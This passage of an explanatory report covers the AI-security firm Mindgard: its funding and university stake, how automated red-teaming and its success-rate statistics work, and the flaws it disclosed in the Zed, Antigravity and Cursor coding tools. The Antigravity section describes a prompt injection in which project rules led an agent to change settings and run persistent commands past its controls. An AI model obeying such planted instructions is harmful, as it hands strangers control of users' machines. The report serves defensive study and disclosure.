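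Mindgard was still tiny. Endole's summary of its 2024 accounts lists 11 employees, up from five the year before, and £7.0m in the bank, up from £2.4m. The new round was a little over £6m. If all of it had arrived by the end of December, the company had used up between £1.5m and £2m of cash over the year. The accounts do not disclose sales, so it is unclear from them how much of the company's spending was covered by customers.

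The two announced rounds add up to about US$12m. In May 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect reported total equity investment of US$14m. The filings do not account for the difference, and CompTrack lists no sizeable share issue between December 2024 and May 2025.

### The university's share, and how it shrinks

The main gap in this history is the size of Lancaster's share in the company. Universities and founders often argue over such shares. *University Equity Stakes in Spin-Outs*, a guide from a group of technology transfer offices called TenU, separates shares given for the invention from shares given for help in forming the company. A university may also buy shares with its own money, like any investor, and the *Independent review* advises leaving those out of the argument.

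The review, by Irene Tracey and Andrew Williamson, appeared in November 2023. It recommended that universities take 10% or less of a company whose intellectual property is only software, and accepted 10% to 25% for life sciences. They reasoned that a software company usually gets less help from its university, needs less capital to develop its product, and can more easily work around the university's intellectual property by writing its own code, whereas a drug company built on a single patent has no such workaround. They allowed for the ranges to be adjusted as technologies such as AI develop. The government accepted all their recommendations.

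Universities had often asked for far more. In the review's survey, the average first offer was 34% of the company, and just over a quarter of founders reported an opening demand of half or more. The final stakes were lower, and the average had fallen from about 25% to about 18% in ten years. The survey did not use a random sample, because nobody had a full list of British spin-outs, and founders with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But the University of Sheffield confirmed that it used to open negotiations at 50% to 60%, and it now takes between 5% and 20%.

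Investors object to a large university stake because it leaves less for the people doing the work, who may then give up. The evidence that this harms companies is modest. Thomas Hellmann and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that larger university stakes slightly reduced the chance of venture capital investment in less science-intensive companies and had no effect on the total invested. Universities also have costs to recover, and most make little or no profit from commercialising research. The review called for public money to cover more of the cost so that universities would have less reason to demand large stakes.

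A university's share of a spin-out shrinks as the company sells new shares to investors, which is called dilution. If the university starts with a fraction *h* and buys no more shares, and the company sells a fraction *s* of its enlarged share capital in each of *k* rounds, the university ends up with *h*(1 − *s*)ᵏ. A 10% holding falls to 8% after one round in which the company sells 20%, to 6.4% after a second, and to about 5.1% after a third.

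Mindgard's founding shareholders gave up more than that in only two rounds. Working backwards from the share total in a later filing gives 1,525,000 shares before August 2023. The table tracks a hypothetical 10% holding of those shares.

| Stage | New shares | Total shares | Part of the company sold | What a 10% holding became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seed round | – | 1,525,000 | – | 10% |
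| August 2023 | 813,975 | 2,338,975 | 35% | 6.5% |
| December 2024 | 1,113,473 | 3,452,448 | 32% | 4.4% |

These totals come from CompTrack's copy of the filings, and the site should be used with caution. The same page lists Mindgard with revenue of £142m and 1,247 employees, which must be placeholder figures. But the share counts are consistent with an independent valuation. At £3.765 each, the shares in existence after the seed round were worth £8.81m, the same valuation the data company Beauhurst gives for Mindgard.

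A shareholding can rise in value even as its percentage of the company falls. The imaginary holder's 152,500 shares were worth about £574,000 at the seed price. If the US$8m bought all the shares issued in December 2024, that round valued Mindgard at about US$25m and the same holding at about US$1.1m. These are paper values, because the holder could not easily have sold the shares and because investors often negotiate the right to be paid first if a company is sold cheaply.

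Garraghan held 794,610 shares after the two rounds, or about 23% of the company on these totals. CompTrack gives 24.7%, which it must have calculated from a smaller total. .406 Ventures held about 16%.

Lancaster's current practice gives a rough idea of how much of Mindgard the university may own. Lancaster University's *Response to Implementation Plan* puts the university's founding stakes generally between 8% and 19%, and never above 25%, with smaller stakes where it has invested less in the underlying work. If Lancaster took a stake in the usual range in 2022 and bought no more shares, it held between 3.5% and 8.4% of Mindgard at the end of 2024. But the response was written after the review's reforms had begun, and Mindgard's founders negotiated when universities were asking for larger stakes.

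## 2023 to 2025: how automated red-teaming of language models works and how to read its results

Microsoft set up a team to attack its own AI systems in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that made a classifier give the wrong answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three months later Microsoft put a language model into its search engine, Bing. Many more products followed, some of which could act on a user's behalf, and the team could no longer test them all by hand. The team wrote PyRIT, a free tool that automates attacks, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products.

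Mindgard also moved toward testing language models. The public page for its command-line tool, which engineers run by typing instructions, lists tests for both language models and image classifiers, including classifiers that read handwritten digits, the easiest targets in the PINCH study. On the same page, Mindgard credits four pieces of outside research with inspiring some of its tests. All four are about language models, and none comes from Lancaster.

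Attacks on language models are harder to score than attacks on classifiers. A tester can check a classifier's answer against a list of correct labels, but a chatbot replies in free text, so a person or a program has to read each reply and decide whether the attack worked. Many of the problems with published success rates come from this decision.

### One test, from greeting to retest

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples tests its chatbot with Mindgard's tool. According to Mindgard's *CLI reference*, the tool can first send a harmless greeting and look at the reply to check that it can reach the chatbot.

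The next step is reconnaissance, in which the tool tries to find out which guardrail the chatbot uses, if any, what its system prompt contains, which tools the model can call, and which text encodings and output formats it can handle. If a guardrail interferes, the tester can use a more forceful setting that sends roughly 100 to 150 extra requests. Good reconnaissance saves effort later. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow encoded instructions, so there is little point in sending them.

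In March 2026, Mindgard announced this as the industry's first reconnaissance capability for AI (Mindgard, 2026). *Advanced Target Profiling for Context-Aware AI Red Teaming*, from the American security company Palo Alto Networks, describes very similar software, which queries a customer's AI system to discover its guardrails, system prompt and rate limits. The bank therefore has a choice of suppliers, whichever company was first.

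The tester also needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. *AI security testing*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts this step before any attack on an agent. The tester lists the agent's tools, its data sources and every route by which outside text can reach it, then checks that the protections work in normal use. Without that check, nobody can tell a protection that failed under attack from one that never worked. Microsoft's team starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it.

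One threat model for the bank is a customer who can only type into the chat box and wants to see someone else's transactions. Mindgard's command-line tool is well suited to simulating this attacker because it normally sends its attacks as user messages. To simulate the fraudster who plants an instruction in a document, the tester has to send the text through the document reader. OWASP advises testing each such route.

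The tester next chooses the attacks. According to Mindgard's *Using custom datasets*, each attack combines a prompt with a technique. The prompt is a request the chatbot ought to refuse, such as one for help with card fraud, and the technique is whatever the attacker does to get the request accepted. The list in Mindgard's *Running a subset of attacks* has ten entries, although the page's examples mention others. Five are jailbreaks. Two look for plain violations, and one of these sends the prompt without a technique, as a baseline. Two test whether the model will produce output that could disrupt the software displaying it. The only entry under prompt injection disguises the user's own request by encoding it, which counts as prompt injection only in the looser sense that some researchers use.

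Mindgard's *AI Safety Datasets* lists four public collections of prompts, one with more than 12,000 prompts about cyberattacks. Mindgard sorts the prompts by subject, such as harassment, malware or personal data, and has a set for financial services. The bank can also supply between 3 and 1,000 prompts of its own, or have the tool write some from a description of what the chatbot must not do.

Generated prompts need checking. Mindgard's *Level Up Your AI Red Teaming* (2025) demonstrates prompt generation for a car salesperson who does not want customers to trick a chatbot into giving cars away. The five prompts express polite curiosity about how people get such deals. None is a request for a free car, so a chatbot could answer all five without breaking the salesperson's rule.

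The tool then sends the attacks, by default once per prompt. In Mindgard's own demonstration, an attack failed four times out of five and succeeded once. The bank can ask for more repeats, which make the test longer. It can also ask Mindgard to enable two modes that try more samples than the standard "fast" one. Some attacks are multi-turn: the tester sets a goal, and the software tries to reach it over a whole conversation.

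A judge must assess every reply. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, distinguish judges that look for particular words or patterns from judges that are themselves language models. Mindgard uses both. Its *Overview* lists simple automatic checks, such as whether the reply is empty. *Policy Violation* describes a language model, hosted by Mindgard, that decides whether a reply breaks a rule the customer has written in ordinary English. The bank's rule might be that the chatbot must never discuss one customer's account with another. Customers can also write filters that remove flags, for example when a guardrail blocked the attack.

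Changing the policy used to judge a chatbot's replies can change its risk score, even when the replies are the same. In Mindgard's *Introducing Policy* (2025), staff took replies already collected from an OpenAI model and judged them again under a stricter policy that required refusals to be brief. The risk scores rose sharply because the model had refused the harmful requests but had often explained why or offered alternatives. Mindgard argues that a long refusal can give an attacker hints. That may sometimes be true, but a bank could reasonably want its chatbot to explain its refusals, in which case the higher score would not be useful to the bank.

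Grouping the flagged replies by technique shows the bank which attacks work but not necessarily what to fix. Mindgard's *Attack library* gives the example of a customer who manipulates a chatbot into promising a refund that the company may then have to honour. If 40 attacks all produced that promise, the report would list 40 successes for a single problem, which a check on every reply that mentions refunds might solve.

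Mindgard recommends four kinds of repair: cleaning up the input, adding guardrails, rewriting the system prompt and hardening the model itself. A bank that rents its model will often have to leave hardening the model to the supplier. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), a study by Mindgard and Lancaster researchers, found that attackers could evade all six of the filters tested, some of them completely.

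When the bank retests the chatbot after a repair, it can set a threshold that stops a bad version from going live. Mindgard's instructions are inconsistent about what the threshold measures. The *CLI reference* defines it as the percentage of tests that must pass, but then states that a result above it counts as a failure, so good results would fail. The tool's public page gives a more sensible rule, that the run fails if any risk score exceeds the threshold.

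One round of attack and repair is rarely enough. Microsoft's team went through several on its Phi-3 language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can create new risks. Passing a retest with the old attacks shows only that those attacks have stopped working. The bank should add attacks that its engineers have not seen, because their repairs may work only against the ones already tested.

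Mindgard's public documentation leaves out several facts that a customer would need to interpret a result. Mindgard promises comprehensive coverage in its *AI Attack Library* but does not give the number of attacks or how often they work. The pages on judging do not name the model that acts as judge or give its error rates, and the pages on thresholds do not explain how the tool calculates a risk score. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of attacks would help criminals and competitors, but publishing the judge's error rates seems less likely to harm anyone.

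### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A fixed library sends the same attacks to every target. The tests are inexpensive to run and repeatable, so the bank can compare this month's results with last month's. But a fixed attack cannot adapt to the chatbot's replies, and developers can train models to refuse well-known attacks.

The alternative is to let another language model write the attacks. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, pioneered this at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They wanted to find questions that made a chatbot give offensive replies, and until then testers had mostly written such questions by hand. Their method had three stages:

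1. An attacking model writes a question.
2. The target model replies to it.
3. A classifier, trained on examples of offensive conversation, scores the reply.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The attacker was another copy of Gopher. Given only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, the attacker wrote 500,000 different questions. The classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive.

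Perez and colleagues then tried to improve the attacker by showing it questions that had already worked and asking for more. This raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker when the classifier scored a reply as offensive and penalized it for writing too differently from before. When they weakened the penalty, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it was repeating one successful line of questioning with small changes.

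An engineer would learn more from the first set of questions, despite its much lower success rate, because it exposed more kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues sorted the successful questions into 100 clusters of similar wording to see what those failures had in common. They also adapted the method to find other faults, including private training data in replies and real hospital telephone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own.

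More recent attackers can hold a conversation. In PyRIT, as Brokman and colleagues describe it, an attacking model sends a message, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack has reached its goal. The loop repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. Such an attacker can build on a partial success, as a human would. But two runs may take quite different paths, which makes it harder to tell whether a repair helped.

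When Brokman and colleagues ran four free tools against four language models, the tools that relied mainly on fixed attacks reported higher success rates than the adaptive ones. This is weak evidence that fixed attacks work better, because the tools did not test for the same failures and each used its own judge to count successes. Nvidia's Garak, which relies largely on fixed attacks, succeeded nearly 70% of the time at getting models to write insecure code but only about 20% of the time with prompts designed to bring out prejudice.

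Mindgard combines the two approaches by using prompts from fixed collections as goals for multi-turn attacks. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), it did this with 100 prompts about toxic content, counting 31 harmful outputs from the prompts alone and more when it added jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. Some of the increase may have come from more effective attacks, but each added technique also gives the same prompt another chance to succeed, and repetition alone would probably raise the count.

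Adaptive attacks can also reduce the customer's work. Mindgard contrasts its product with the free tools Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, which organisations must configure, run and interpret themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) also criticises the effort such tools require, and proposes that the tester state an objective in plain language and let an agent assemble the attacks. Each is arguing for its own approach, but the complaint is fair. Even with an agent, someone still has to check that it tested the right thing.

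### Three calculations

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as successful. If the judge scores 30 of 1,000 attempts as successful, the rate is 3%. Three calculations show how much a reader can miss by looking only at this rate.

Suppose an attack on the bank's chatbot works 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, by the formula given earlier. If one success exposes another customer's bank statement, the 63% matters more to the bank than the 1%.

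Now suppose the bank sends an attack 300 times and it never works. The bank still cannot conclude that the attack is impossible. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so they would treat 1% as roughly the highest rate consistent with the result. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the bank would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

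The shortcut does not work for very small numbers of attempts, but the full calculation does. After five failures and no successes, the true rate could be as high as 45%. After a single failure, the most that Mindgard's default setting can record for any one prompt, it could be as high as 95%. Running hundreds of different prompts once each gives a decent estimate of their average success rate, but very little information about any one of them.

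The third calculation is about the judge. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 replies under attack, 20 of which are actually harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged as a success | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The tool reports 67 successes among 1,000 replies, a rate of 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are harmless, so an engineer has to read all 67 to find the 18 harmful ones. The tool also misses two harmful replies, which are among the 933 unflagged ones that nobody is likely to read.

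The judge's errors also make a repair look less effective than it is. If the bank halves the number of harmful replies to 10, the judge will flag about 58 replies instead of 67, so the reported rate will fall by only about an eighth. The judge would flag about 50 replies even if the chatbot never gave a harmful one.

The bank can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags. The reported rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), so the true rate is about (reported rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). In the example this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. To estimate *t* and *f*, people have to label a sample of replies by hand, including some that the judge did not flag, because checking only the flagged replies would not reveal the harmful ones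 it missed.

The judge in this example is better than some real ones. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of the four tools. Garak did worst, with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which use language models as judges, were the most reliable, and PyRIT made the fewest errors. The team tested versions from the second half of 2024, and the tools have changed since. It did not test Mindgard's product, so readers cannot use these error rates in place of the ones Mindgard leaves out.

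Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models were adequate judges of simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and the science of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, the researchers had to ask specialists whether a reply was dangerous. A bank could have the same difficulty with advice about pensions or tax, which may read well but be wrong.

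### When two success rates can be compared

Readers may want to compare success rates between two models, two vendors, or the same chatbot before and after a repair. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for such comparisons. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must accurately measure what it is supposed to measure. They show that well-known studies have failed both conditions.

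Many differences in attack success rates come from what a study counts. Researchers often report the share of goals that an attacker reached rather than the share of attempts that worked, and they count a goal as reached if any attempt at it worked. Suppose a tester has ten goals for the bank's chatbot, tries each 50 times, and reaches each exactly once. The success rate is 2% if the study counts attempts and 100% if it counts goals.

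Real results can differ almost as much. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues studied a public website where people practise attacking language models (*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Fewer than 2% of messages succeeded, but people eventually solved 49% of the challenges they attempted.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine one misleading comparison. The inventors of a jailbreak method had reported that it worked on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established rival. But they collected only one reply per request for the rival, and 392 for their own method, from which they kept the most promising. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so these figures don't show whether the new method is better.

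To test how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks achieve little more than repeating the plain request. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may behave differently, but more attempts give more chances of success on any model whose replies vary.

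The choice of prompts can also make a measurement misleading. The 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of leading AI companies, and between 31% and 52% of them worked on the first attempt with no jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought only one of ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Answering such innocent requests is not a failure by the model. Mindgard's prompts about free cars have the same weakness.

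Even a single judge can make different kinds of mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it tends to miss harmful replies from the first system and flag harmless ones from the second, so it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%. A buyer would wrongly choose the first system as safer. To show that this can happen in practice, they cite a study in which judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful ones.

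A bank comparing two models should therefore use the same prompts, number of attempts and rules for both, and have people check a sample of verdicts for each. The same applies to comparisons over time. Mindgard shows customers a graph of flagged replies from one test to the next, which is useful as long as the policy and attacks stay the same. It is best not to compare success rates from different vendors unless the vendors reveal how they counted.

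Vendors' verbal grades need similar caution. In *Interpreting Results*, Lakera, another company that tests AI products, defines the risk score as the percentage of attacks that succeeded and rates anything up to 25% as "low" severity. If a single attack worked a quarter of the time, a criminal would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The grade also doesn't account for the damage attacks do. A chatbot that swears in half of the tests would get a worse grade than one that hands over a customer's savings in one test out of 50.

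### Automated and manual attacks compared

Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the practice website Crucible. Visitors try to make a language model reveal a secret or misuse a tool, either by typing messages by hand or by writing a program to send them. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. The team counted each person's work on each challenge as one case. People solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they worked on only by hand.

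The automated group had only 347 cases, about 5% of the total. More than half were hybrids, in which the person used both manual and automated methods. The hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated cases. This seems at odds with the paper's advice to combine human creativity with automation. The hybrids may have done worse because people turned to a second method when the first one failed, so the hybrids included more of the hard cases.

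These figures do not show that automation caused the difference. People chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program probably already know more about attacking models. They also care enough to spend time on it. The way the team sorted the sessions may have widened the gap further. It automatically labelled any session of ten messages or fewer as manual, so visitors who gave up after a few minutes counted as failures of manual testing, though those who succeeded that quickly counted as successes. The team used two language models to classify less obvious sessions, and one identified 580 automated sessions while the other identified 881.

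Much of automation's success came from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, against eight for manual ones. In one challenge, a program got a model to reveal a hidden database table on the 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person got the secret out of a model in 12 messages by presenting the request as a game.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes. Automation did not have the higher success rate on every challenge. In the most popular one, 27% of automated cases succeeded, compared with 33% of manual ones, and on many challenges only a handful of people used automation.

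The Crucible data support using automation for thorough searching, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a skilled person given the same time. They may also be out of date, because the automated attacks in the study often tried variations of one approach. Agents that plan their own attacks may now do some of what only people did then.

People were already testing models on a large scale before automation took hold. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks that people had made on Anthropic's models. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but size made no clear difference for the other types. Collections like this are expensive, but they include prompts that attacking models tend to miss. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with ones written by paid human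 attackers, and found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with between 2% and 19% of the generated ones. People provoked the chatbot more openly, while the attacking model more often found innocent questions that drew offensive replies, so testing with only one of the two would have missed some failures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft take a similar view. They credit PyRIT with finding serious flaws faster and covering more risks, and say that repeated automated attempts help them estimate how often a failure will occur. But they rely on people to decide which risks matter, judge specialist answers and work out how a reply would come across in another culture. They have also studied how chatbots respond to users in distress, such as bereaved people, and doubt that automated tools can judge whether those replies are acceptable.

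Human testers also look beyond the model. In one operation, Microsoft's testers stole private data by combining several weaknesses by hand. The steps included finding the names of internal functions and getting the system to run a program that used them. In another operation, they found that an AI product for processing videos relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software. An attacker could have used a specially made video file to reach the company's internal systems. The flaw did not involve the language model, so a tool that only sent prompts to the model would not have found it.

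## 2025 to 2026: flaws reported in coding tools and chatbots, and how their makers answered

Some of Mindgard's best-known findings are ordinary software flaws inside AI products, like the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers found. Three of its disclosures concern coding tools, where agents have made old kinds of flaw more dangerous and added new ones.

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a program for writing, running and testing other programs. Recent IDEs let the programmer hand work to an agent, which reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. An attacker who fools the agent's model may therefore be able to run commands on the computer with the programmer's own access, whereas a person still has to act on a bad answer from a chatbot that can only talk.

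Suppose one of the bank's programmers downloads a free project from the internet to try it. It normally arrives as a repository, a folder of code with a record of past changes. The folder may also contain settings for the IDE and instructions for its agent, all written by a stranger. If these can start a program on the programmer's computer, the stranger can read the passwords stored there or slip a change into the bank's own software. John Swanson, head of security at Zed Industries, which makes the Zed editor, warns in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* (2025) that one compromised developer account can put whole ecosystems of software at risk.

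Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* reports a warning from the security company Novee that agents add to the danger because they may work on unfamiliar code without anyone watching. Novee had found a flaw that an agent could trigger by itself during a routine task. All three of Mindgard's findings in IDEs concern the related question of how far an IDE should trust a folder that its user has just opened.

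### Zed: two flaws and one month to fix them

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. This gives the maker time to protect its users before attackers learn of the flaw, and the prospect of publication encourages it to act promptly. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* prioritizes letting the maker improve its product but also calls for timely publication.

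Mindgard's dealings with Zed came close to this ideal. According to Mindgard's *Zed IDE Vulnerabilities & Coordinated Disclosure*, the company began examining the editor on 14 November 2025 and found two flaws the same day. Both let the settings inside a repository name a program that Zed would start without asking.

The first flaw involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Zed launched any tool listed in the project's settings as soon as the user opened the project. The second involved language servers, helper programs that an editor runs for a particular programming language. Zed launched these when the user opened a code file. Mindgard acknowledges that the second flaw is unrelated to AI. Either flaw let a stranger's project run commands with the user's access.

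Mindgard sent the details on 16 November. Zed confirmed receipt the next day, and on 21 November it set 10 December as its target for a fix. On 8 December Zed asked for another week because its engineers wanted to close similar routes that Mindgard had not demonstrated. Mindgard agreed and checked an advance copy of the new version. Both companies published on 17 December.

Zed now opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode. Until the user agrees to trust the project, the editor ignores its settings and does not start the tools or language servers they name. Swanson expects most people to grant permission once and move on, so the protection depends on users stopping to think about the rare project that deserves suspicion. GCVE's *Zed IDE Arbitrary Code Execution via untrusted repository with poisoned .git/config* (2026) records a later flaw that let a malicious repository run commands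 even when the user had opened it as untrusted. Zed has also fixed this flaw.

The MCP flaw is listed in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each flaw a standard identifier. OSV's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025) rates its severity as high, at 7.7 out of 10.

### Antigravity: a back door that survived reinstallation

Google released Antigravity, an IDE designed around agents, on 18 November 2025. *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a flaw that Mindgard found in it the next day. A project can include rules for the agent, such as which coding style to use. Antigravity's system prompt instructed the model to follow user-defined rules without exception, and the model followed a downloaded project's rules just as strictly.

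Mindgard showed that a malicious project could use this to make the agent alter Antigravity's own settings, which lie outside the project folder. Antigravity then ran a command chosen by the attacker every time it started, whichever project the user opened, even after the user had removed and reinstalled it. Mindgard's test command only wrote a harmless text file, but an attacker could have used the same access to install ransomware or steal data.

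Several controls should have prevented this. Mindgard turned off the agent's access to files outside the project and its automatic running of commands, and chose the mode with the most human review. The attack still worked, and no prompt appeared for the user to approve it. Users did see a prompt about whether they trusted a project, but if they answered no, the agent, which was the product's main feature, never finished loading.

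Google closed Mindgard's report on 21 November as intended behaviour and said it already knew about the problem. It pointed to a public list of two known issues, leaking data and running commands, both through prompt injection. Mindgard objected that its finding matched neither, and Google reopened the report the same day.

Mindgard's claim that its finding was not prompt injection is hard to accept. It argues that the agent was obeying a rules file, as Google had designed it to do, but a stranger wrote the rules and the model followed them as if its user had, which is what prompt injection means. Mindgard has a stronger case about the exceptions in Google's list. The entry on running commands covered only users who had let the agent run commands automatically. Google invited researchers to report any case where that setting was off, and Mindgard's attack worked with it off.

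Mindgard published its findings on 25 November, six days after first reporting the flaw to Google and four days after Google reopened the report. Mindgard called the flaw "deliberately unmitigated by Google", which fairly described Google's first answer but not its position after reopening the report. Later that day Google replied that its product team would decide whether a fix was needed, and that the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward. Google had had very little time to change how the product treats its instructions. Still, a public warning had some value, because Google had at first refused to fix the flaw and Mindgard could find no setting that protected users. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December 2025, records no fix.

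Google has fixed at least one other serious flaw in Antigravity. Researchers at Pillar Security found that an attacker could misuse the agent's file-search tool to run programs even in the IDE's strictest security mode, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in April. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) lists it as prompt injection that led to code execution. Google evidently does not dismiss all such flaws as known issues.

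### Cursor: seven months without an answer

Cursor, an IDE from Anysphere, had more than seven million active users in 2026 by Mindgard's count. On Windows, it looked for Git, the program that records a repository's changes, in several places, including the project the user had just opened. If a stranger had planted a program there under the right name, Cursor ran it without asking and ran it again at intervals while the project stayed open. In *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator, which kept opening new windows.

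Cursor ran the planted program during its normal start-up, before the user had typed anything to the agent, so the attacker did not have to manipulate a model. Better training or a guardrail would not have prevented the attack, and the flaw would have been just as serious in an editor without AI. Security specialists call this an untrusted search path, and Mindgard lists several other tools built around Git whose makers had already fixed versions of it.

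Mindgard dates its discovery and first report to 15 December 2025, though Ofonagoro, in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (2026), dates the report to 14 December. Mindgard wrote to Cursor's published address for security reports and got no confirmation, so Aaron Portnoy, the Mindgard researcher who wrote up the flaw, asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact. Cursor's head of security then explained that an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard to resubmit through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

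HackerOne first closed the report as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but got no answer, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Mindgard published its findings on 14 July 2026, seven months after the first report, and said the flaw was still present.

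Mindgard's post gives two counts of the versions Cursor released in the meantime, "197+" and "more than 70", and a follow-up post gives nearly two hundred. The counts may cover different periods or kinds of release, but Mindgard does not explain the difference. Even by the lower count, Cursor had plenty of opportunities to ship a fix.

Whether the flaw was still open on the day of publication is also uncertain. Mindgard wrote that the flaw remained in the latest version it had tested, but Gridinsoft's *Cursor git.exe Flaw* dates the last verified test to 30 April, ten weeks earlier. Just after publication, a Cursor spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the company was "addressing" the problem. Press reports later quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. If that date is right, Cursor had a fix before publication but had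 not told the people who reported the flaw. Ofonagoro also reports that Cursor quietly patched the flaw shortly before the disclosure.

In its public reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor admits that it did not respond to Mindgard promptly but defends ruling the report out of scope. It describes a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories and tools to bring in. It argues that the risk was narrow because the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder that already contained the malicious program. It also says that customers who handle suspicious repositories can turn on Workspace Trust, a restricted mode like Zed's.

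Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* answers that programmers open unfamiliar repositories every day to inspect them, and have always been able to do so without running the code inside. Users can share responsibility only for decisions they see, and Cursor gave them no warning. Workspace Trust was off by default, and turning it on disabled the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard also doubts that Workspace Trust would have blocked this flaw, which acted while the project was still loading. The later gap in Zed's untrusted mode makes that doubt reasonable.

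Mindgard's argument is stronger. Cursor's point about narrow conditions is about how many people were at risk, but it doesn't explain why an editor should look for its own tools in a stranger's folder. Cursor has since conceded this in practice. It updated its reply in August 2026, saying that the IDE no longer looks for Git in the open folder and rejects any copy it finds there, and advised users to move to version 3.13.25 or later.

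In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer criticised how the company had announced the fix. They wrote that their security team had paused use of the product when the news broke. They could find only press reports of a fix, which are not enough for most security reviews without a statement from Cursor. Cursor's staff confirmed that the underlying behaviour had changed and called the criticism fair.

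The security firm VulnCheck published the official CVE record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), on 17 July, three days after Mindgard's post. It scored the flaw at 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. In the same record, the American cybersecurity agency CISA rated the potential technical impact as total but judged that attackers could not automate the attack. Those two ratings fit both sides' claims fairly well, since the flaw was very damaging to victims but an attacker had to get each one to open the folder. Gridinsoft found no report of a real attack by mid-July.

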